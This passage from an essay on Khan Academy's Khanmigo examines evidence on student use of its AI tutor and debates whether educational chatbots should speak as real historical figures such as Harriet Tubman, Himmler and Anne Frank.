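Khan's argument also assumes that students will want to talk to the software. For Khanmigo as a whole, Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reports over 108 million interactions since 2023, but also that only around 15% of students with access "engage with it". Khan Academy does not define that phrase, which may or may not mean regular use. DiCerbo told Education Week (2025) that she was a little disheartened by how often some teachers used the AI mainly to write multiple-choice questions. She wanted students to make more use of conversational activities such as Ignite My Curiosity, which introduces them to ideas in unfamiliar subjects.

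The most detailed evidence comes from mathematics. Oreopoulos and Low ran a two-year randomized trial in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, with students who were below grade level and attended daily remedial sessions. In each school they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in those sessions. The other grades continued their usual sessions, which in most schools used other mathematics software.

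The Khan Academy group gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more over a school year, a small improvement. Earlier research on Khan Academy without AI found similar gains for each hour of practice. The students received the exercises and the tutor together, so the trial cannot separate their effects, but the exercises alone could explain the gains.

Almost all the students (96%) tried Khanmigo at least once, but the typical student wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of the messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the rest were short answers to Khanmigo's questions or clicks on suggested prompts. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically soon after the page loaded, and the researchers detected no change in how often students wrote to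 it.

*Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* (Barshay, 2026) and *Scientists Gave 12-Year-Olds Access to an AI Tutor* (Tangermann, 2026) describe the same trial, although press coverage can give the impression of several. Two institutions circulated the trial as a working paper. Both articles overstate its findings a little. Barshay writes that the tutor added nothing, which the trial could not establish. Tangermann writes that most students sent off-topic messages, but such messages made up only 9.3% of the total. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a companion trial in the same district that tested a different platform, NUMI.

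Khan welcomed the Tennessee results in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. He prefers the figure of 0.14 standard deviations, the estimated effect of taking part for the whole second year. The researchers calculated it by scaling up the overall result to allow for students who had left the remedial programme, though Khan describes it as a comparison of those who stayed. He also accepts that students used Khanmigo infrequently.

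Khan had already called Khanmigo "a non-event" for a lot of students that spring, in an interview with the education news site Chalkbeat that the Miami Herald republished as *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. He compared it to sitting at the back of a classroom and waiting for students to ask for help, which most won't do. Khan later wrote that the first version had not changed learning as much as many had hoped, but he rejected the conclusion that AI tutoring had failed. Oreopoulos made a similar distinction, telling Chalkbeat that the technology was ready for a keen student. Saanvi seems to be one, but Oreopoulos said most students don't use it that way.

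None of these figures measures the character chats, and no published study seems to show whether students who use the chats go on to read more. The chats could be more popular than the mathematics tutor, which students in Tennessee used for remedial exercises and which would not give them the answer. The Gatsby and Rembrandt chatbots answer questions freely and ask about the student's interests.

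A mathematics program called Goblins offers a little support for this. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that half of 6,000 middle school students in Arizona used it for at least two problems a week, a good result for educational software. Jing Liu, who studied it, suspects that students liked talking aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher. But teachers also chose the problems and the tutor spoke several languages, which may have encouraged students to use it too. Only 6% of the students used it for half an hour a week or more.

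The redesigned Khanmigo offers help without being asked after a student gets a problem wrong, and Khan told Barshay that he plans to give students credit for working through a mistake with it. A wrong answer doesn't trigger a chat with Harriet Tubman, so a student still has to choose to start one or a teacher has to assign it.

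## Whether an AI should speak as a real person

Some critics would object to the character chats even if the characters made no mistakes and students loved them, because they don't want software to say "I" as Harriet Tubman. They make at least four complaints, often in the same angry post. The chats might deceive students into believing they have heard from the real person. They might misrepresent that person by inventing words and opinions. They use people who never agreed to it, perhaps in ways those people would have found degrading. And when the subject is slavery or genocide, a cheerful chatbot can make the suffering seem milder than it was. The New Atlantis' *The Speech of the Dead* similarly distinguishes between hoaxes, grave-robbing and exploitation.

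A label such as "AI simulation" mainly addresses the complaint about deception, though it seems rare for users to mistake a chatbot for the real person. Fatima Koumbassa, the Boston student who questioned chatbot versions of historical figures, said she never did. Mair, Saha and colleagues argue in *'Digital necromancy'* (2023) that people are not routinely confused by such media. They call general worries about digital necromancy, the use of AI to conjure up the dead, "wildly overblown".

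But people who know a machine is talking can still respond as if it were a person. Brockell, quoted in 21Ninety, wrote that "a small part of me wanted to give sincere answers" to the simulated Tubman's questions. The Yale Review's *When AI Speaks for the Dead* discusses a more serious example, from an Arizona courtroom in 2025. Another driver had shot Christopher Pelkey dead, and Pelkey's family played a video in which an AI simulation of him forgave the killer. His sister had written the script and the video announced that it was AI, but the judge called the forgiveness genuine.

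A label does less to address misrepresentation, because it warns students that a character may be wrong without identifying the errors. It does not address concerns about respect, because anyone who thinks it wrong to invent words for Harriet Tubman will still think so when students know an AI wrote them.

### The reaction to the Tubman interview

Most of the published objections to Brockell's interview concerned respect. *The Washington Post Published An Interview With AI Harriet Tubman* (Keenan, 2023) collected several from Twitter. CiCi Adams, a journalist at NBC BLK, called the interview unethical as both journalism and technology, and said that people usually use such advances to "disparage, exploit, and caricature Black folks". The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote, "Let our General rest in peace," adding that Tubman had worked harder than anyone ever should have to. Kaitlyn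 Greenidge, the features director of Harper's Bazaar, scorned the idea that an algorithm could "approximate the consciousness of one of our greatest liberators". Another user pointed out that Tubman gave speeches and interviews while she was alive, which the newspaper could have printed.

A more accurate chatbot might partly satisfy the user who wanted Tubman's recorded words, but it would not address Prescod-Weinstein's objection, which applies even to a perfect simulation. Adams worried about whom technology companies choose to imitate and who benefits. Black Enterprise's *Khan Academy Is On The Wrong Side Of History And Intelligence* expanded on this, reporting that many Black users were horrified at the thought of "digitally exhuming" an ancestor. It connected their reaction to a belief that the makers of such bots care little about living Black people.

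Khan describes the backlash differently in *Brave New Words*. He says the article's comments and social media were far more negative than Brockell was, as social media "almost always" is. He writes that the critics focused on whether the simulation used language as Tubman would have and on its trouble with questions historians haven't settled, and that only "a few" thought it disrespectful to try to simulate a revered figure at all. Nobody has counted the comments, so he may be right about the numbers. But he doesn't mention race, which was central to what Adams and Greenidge wrote, and his reply that the perfect shouldn't be the enemy of the good answers only the critics who wanted a better simulation.

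### Why Tubman was harder than Einstein

The simulated Einstein attracted no comparable anger, although it also attributed invented words to a dead man. Einstein published for half a century and left a huge archive of letters, along with recordings of his voice, so people can use his own writing to correct a chatbot that misrepresents him. He also chose the Hebrew University of Jerusalem to look after his papers.

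Tubman had much less control over how people heard her. Maryland law treated her as property, and her words survive only as other people wrote them down. Even admirers who recorded her words could be condescending. Her biographer Sarah Bradford compared her to Joan of Arc but also called her "this poor black woman" and regretted that Harriet Beecher Stowe, who wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, hadn't turned Tubman's life into a thrilling tale. White entertainers in blackface meanwhile made a living imitating Black speech. Black readers in 2023 therefore had reasons to distrust a new imitation of Tubman that physicists, for example, do not have with an imitation of Einstein.

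One story suggests what Tubman might have thought of a chatbot speaking as her. According to Bradford, fellow workers at a Philadelphia hotel invited her to see *Uncle Tom's Cabin* on stage, and she refused, saying that she had seen the real thing and had no heart to watch her people's sufferings played out in a theatre. The story is slim evidence, and the wording is Bradford's. Tubman also spoke to audiences about her life for years, though she was telling the story herself.

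Simulating Harriet Tubman's voice raises a further difficulty because there is no known recording of it, whereas an animation of her face could at least start from a photograph. Wallace and Peeler's *Harriet Tubman's Deep Voice* begins with Deep Nostalgia, an animation feature that the genealogy company MyHeritage launched in 2021 to make people in old photographs blink, smile and turn their heads.

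Still, people have long played Tubman in the first person without this kind of outcry. The Harlem Renaissance playwright May Miller put her on stage in a one-act play in 1935. University of Delaware Library's *Harriet Tubman* describes Miller's version as a larger-than-life figure before whom the other characters fall to their knees. The Lincoln Presidential Foundation's *Conversations with Harriet Tubman* (2020) advertised a first-person programme that Kathryn Harris presented as Tubman in June 2020. Anyone who objects to Khanmigo's Tubman but not to these portrayals needs to explain the difference.

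### Williamsburg, *Lincoln* and *Hamilton*

Khan defends the chats by citing this kind of precedent. He compares the simulations to the actors at Colonial Williamsburg, who study the lives of the people they play and answer visitors' questions about them. He also mentions Steven Spielberg's film *Lincoln*, which freely fills in what might have happened, and the musical *Hamilton*. As a boy he thought of Alexander Hamilton as a dry figure who had something to do with early banking, but his daughter and her friends had memorised every line of the show by the age of ten.

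The comparison does show that inventing speech for the dead is not wrong in itself. Nobody knows what Lincoln said to his wife in private, and few people think the film wronged him by guessing. If the only problem with Khanmigo's Tubman were that the real Tubman never spoke those sentences, Miller's play would have the same problem.

However, a film has an author and a fixed script. In 2013 Joe Courtney, a congressman from Connecticut, noticed that *Lincoln* shows two of his state's representatives voting against the Thirteenth Amendment, when all four had voted for it. The screenwriter, Tony Kushner, admitted changing the votes and explained why. Courtney could catch the error because everyone who saw the film saw the same scene, and he knew whom to ask. A Khanmigo character gives each student a different answer, and no one at Khan Academy chooses the false statements. *Hamilton* also makes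 its inventions obvious. An audience watching the founders rap is unlikely to take the lyrics as their actual words, whereas the simulated Washington speaks in plain prose, like someone giving evidence.

Williamsburg is a closer match, because its actors improvise too. Khanmigo has the advantage of a transcript that a teacher can read the next morning, whereas a visitor's conversation with an actor usually leaves no record. The actors' advantages are their knowledge and judgement. Bill Barker played Jefferson there for more than 25 years, and an actor in his position can see that a child is upset and drop the role. Khanmigo's characters can also step out of their roles, as the simulated Tubman did when it refused Brockell's more modern questions by calling itself an AI simulation. But the period rule prompted those refusals, and it would not prompt a character to step out when a question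 well within the period, such as one about whipping, had upset the student who asked it.

Williamsburg has also had a controversy much like Khan's. In October 1994 its African American department re-enacted an eighteenth-century sale of enslaved people, and civil rights groups protested that the show would trivialise slavery. Christy Coleman, the Black historian who ran the department and played one of the people for sale, asked the crowd beforehand to judge only after watching. Jack Gravely of the Virginia NAACP, who had come to protest, said afterwards that he had changed his mind. The re-enactment was about as painful as a first-person performance can be, yet it won over at least one opponent. This was partly because someone with knowledge and standing took responsibility for it in person, which nobody does when a student chats with Tubman at home.

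### Himmler's regrets

The complaint that AI characters soften historical suffering is easiest to judge from two products other than Khanmigo. The first is Historical Figures Chat, an app that Sidhant Chadda released in January 2023, with around 20,000 characters running on GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. Bunk, a website that collects writing about history, reports that the app's Heinrich Himmler said of his legacy, "Unfortunately, my actions went much further than I intended." The character went on to express regret for terrible acts committed in his name. The real Himmler, who directed the murder of Europe's Jews, told SS officers in October 1943 that the extermination was a glorious page in their history.

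Chadda's filter probably helps to explain the apology. In remarks that NDTV repeats from NBC News, he said that he omitted the entire response when he detected racist, sexist or hateful output. Such a filter removes what an unrepentant Nazi would say but lets an apology through. The Forward's *Artificial intelligence chat app lets you talk to virtual high-ranking Nazis* (2023) reports that every conversation opened with a warning that it might not be historically accurate. The app charged extra for Hitler, and its description promised to make users feel that they were "really talking to these historical figures".

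Zane Cooper, a doctoral student with a master's degree in history, got a similar apology from the app's Henry Ford, who said he deeply regretted his antisemitic articles. Cooper objected that the app attributed remorse to people who had never shown any. That is true of Himmler but not quite of Ford, who signed a public apology in 1927 while facing a libel suit. But another man had drafted that apology, and Ford accepted a medal from Nazi Germany in 1938, so the chatbot had presented a public relations statement as sincere remorse.

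The Himmler character seems hard to fix, because an accurate version would produce Nazi propaganda for schoolchildren on request, while a safe version would mislead them about what he believed. An ordinary article can quote his 1943 speech and explain it, since the writer doesn't have to speak as Himmler. Published descriptions of Khanmigo's characters mention Genghis Khan but no Nazis, so Khan Academy may have avoided the worst of this problem by choosing them carefully.

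### Who killed Anne Frank

The second case is a chatbot of Anne Frank made by staff at SchoolAI, a Utah company that lets teachers set up chatbots for their classes. In January 2025 the Berlin historian Henrik Schönemann tried it and found that it avoided blaming the Nazis for her death. In *Schools Using AI Emulation of Anne Frank*, Wilkins quotes its suggestion to remember the importance of learning from the past "instead of focusing on blame". Schönemann called the chatbot "a kind of grave-robbing" and said it violated every premise of Holocaust education. He objected both to the disrespect for Anne Frank and to what students would learn, and better answers from the chatbot could address only the second objection.

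SchoolAI's *Strengthening ethical AI in classrooms* (2025) explains why the Anne Frank character did not say who killed her. The prompt strictly instructed it to keep replies short, stay "in character" and focus on the theme of a lesson. When someone asked who had killed her, the character replied, "I died of illness in a concentration camp," and turned to building a better future. Each instruction seems to have contributed. A short reply has room for the cause of death but not for who ran the camp. A character who must remain Anne cannot stop to explain the Holocaust as a historian would, and the lesson's theme presumably led it to talk about a better future. SchoolAI found nothing in the prompt that would directly minimise the events, so the omission apparently came from instructions that looked harmless.

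"In character" is also an odd description of what the model did. The real Anne Frank knew who was hunting her. In October 1942 she wrote in her diary that her Jewish friends were being deported and that English radio was reporting that the Germans were gassing people. The diary stops three days before her arrest in August 1944, so any first-person account attributed to her of Bergen-Belsen, where she died, is fiction.

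SchoolAI changed its prompts so that historical characters answer hard questions directly and add context, even if this breaks character. The new sample answer from its Anne Frank chatbot names Bergen-Belsen and includes a bracketed note that the Nazi regime orchestrated the Holocaust. This is an improvement, but the answer identifies who was responsible only in the note. The character still says only that her family "were discovered and deported", then adds that "despite the tragedy" she believed in the goodness of people. Anne Frank wrote something close to that in her diary in July 1944, about three weeks before her arrest. The chatbot has her say it after her death, which makes her seem to forgive what happened in the camp, though no one knows whether she did.

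The company called the question of why it lets AI play real people "a fair critique". It replied that these conversations make learning more personally engaging, and that it trusts teachers to make sure students understand they are watching a role-play. It also promised content warnings, guidelines written with historians, and an advisory board that would first settle its position on role-play. Teachers it consulted said that students loved the characters, but wanted more detail and direct citations. The practice has continued in Utah. In *I worry about what A.I. will do to our students* (2025), a letter published in The Salt Lake Tribune that September, an educator responds to the newspaper's report of a class talking to an AI Anne Frank.

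### Permission from the dead, and from their families

Black Enterprise argues that simulating people who "can't consent" violates the standards for AI ethics that UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021. But if lack of consent were enough to make a portrayal wrong, most biographies and Miller's play would be wrong too. Relatives can sometimes give permission instead. When the BBC's online teaching service made a writing course with an AI Agatha Christie, her great-grandson James Prichard insisted that everything be in her own words, according to The A.V. Club's *BBC using AI Agatha Christie to teach writing course*. The Scholarly Kitchen (2025) describes a team of more than 100 people, a script assembled from Christie's letters, interviews and other material, and a long search for an actor to play her. The family could approve the course's text because it was fixed, which isn't possible with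 a free conversation.

The estate of Martin Luther King Jr., one of Khanmigo's characters, closely monitors the use of his name. In October 2025, users of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, made realistic and sometimes demeaning clips of King. At the estate's request, OpenAI paused videos of him while it strengthened its guardrails for historical figures. OpenAI acknowledged a free-speech interest in depicting such figures but said that public figures and their families should ultimately control the use of their likeness.

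A text chat for a class is much milder. It has no face or voice, students can't use it to make a video of King committing a crime, and a teacher can read the whole exchange. It is also less likely to reach strangers who don't know what it is, although the Tubman interview shows that a chat can spread once someone publishes it. But students who ask the simulated King about a modern protest or his marriage could still get words he never said, and two of his children are still alive. Khan Academy does not appear to have said whether it consulted King's estate.

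Giving families control would create problems of its own. The King estate had licensed the film rights to his speeches elsewhere when Ava DuVernay made *Selma* (2014), so she wrote new ones for him, and the estate's control produced more invented speech. Families also disagree. In 2002 an association of Thomas Jefferson's descendants voted against admitting the descendants of Sally Hemings, an enslaved woman with whom, most historians believe, he had children. A Jefferson chatbot that needed the association's approval might have had little to say about her. It seems better to consult families and affected communities without giving them a veto. IHRA's *New UNESCO report warns that Generative AI threatens Holocaust memory* recommends something similar, asking technology companies to work with survivors, their descendants, educators and historians. (IHRA is the International Holocaust Remembrance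 Alliance.)

People sometimes leave evidence of whether they would have wanted an AI to impersonate them after their death. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots and AI Are Pushing the Boundaries Across US Classrooms* (2025) describes Nate Fairchild, who customised a chatbot to play Elie Wiesel for eighth graders reading *Night*, Wiesel's memoir of the Holocaust. "Is that gonna get weird?" he asked them. Wiesel died in 2016, but in a 1978 New York Times article he had attacked a television drama about the Holocaust for mixing fact with fiction. He would probably have disliked the chatbot, and the students could already learn about his experience from his memoir.

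Living people can speak for themselves, which makes it harder to justify inventing their answers. The Obama chatbot gave Education Week a false account of his opposition to a law, but Obama himself could be asked, and a false quotation could still hurt him. SchoolAI's *Historic Figure Chatbot* is intended only for "deceased, historically significant individuals". Fictional characters such as Gatsby raise the fewest difficulties because they have no dignity to injure or family to upset, so a bad simulation wrongs at most the author.

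### Warner's case against the chatbots

John Warner, a writer who taught college writing for many years, argues in "Just say no to historical figure chatbots: Against digital necromancy" (June 2024) that schools should not use historical chatbots at all. The models make things up, he says, and students could instead read what the person wrote or what scholars have written since. He also objects that a chatbot produces language with emotional and moral force without feeling or meaning anything. Most of all, he finds it grotesque to reduce someone who lived to a chatbot and tell students that this is a fitting way to honour that life.

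Warner's point about meaning explains why someone might accept Miller's Tubman and reject Khanmigo's. Miller had something to say about Tubman and chose each line to say it. The Chicago Tribune's *Why I'm against 'digital necromancy,' like the AI-driven Agatha Christie writing course* shows that Warner also opposed the Christie course, but his point works less well there. People chose the course's script from Christie's own words, and an actor performed it. To reject that too, he needs the stronger claim that recreating the dead with AI is wrong even when people control what the recreation says, and that claim is hard to hold without also having doubts about some films.

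A high school English teacher gave Warner one of the better replies. He argued that students will meet these chatbots outside school anyway, so he had a class interview a simulated Holden Caulfield, the narrator of *The Catcher in the Rye*, and judge it against the novel. Many decided that it was a poor imitation or taught them little. He later found that this class thought Character.AI was dumb, while another class that had not done the exercise was hooked on it. Warner accepted that the exercise had some value but thought that doing it once would be enough and that students should be free to refuse. The teacher did not think the bots were a great way to teach literature. His exercise is a good reason to show students a character chat but a weak reason to teach history with one, and it works just as well with a fictional character, so it doesn't require an AI to speak as a real person.

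Mair and colleagues respond differently, arguing that people have always kept up relationships with their dead and that AI extends those practices. This argument is persuasive for a widow who talks to a simulation of her husband, but a seventh grader with an assignment on Tubman has no such relationship to continue.

Schools could also use chatbots that discuss historical figures without impersonating them. In 2017 the Anne Frank House, a museum in Amsterdam, launched a chatbot that answered questions about her life (Anne Frank House, 2017), and IHRA described it as a way to chat with the museum. A chatbot like that can say who killed Anne Frank without pretending to be her. It may be less exciting than talking to "Anne", as Khan would presumably argue, but no published study seems to have compared a class using the character with a class using the museum guide.
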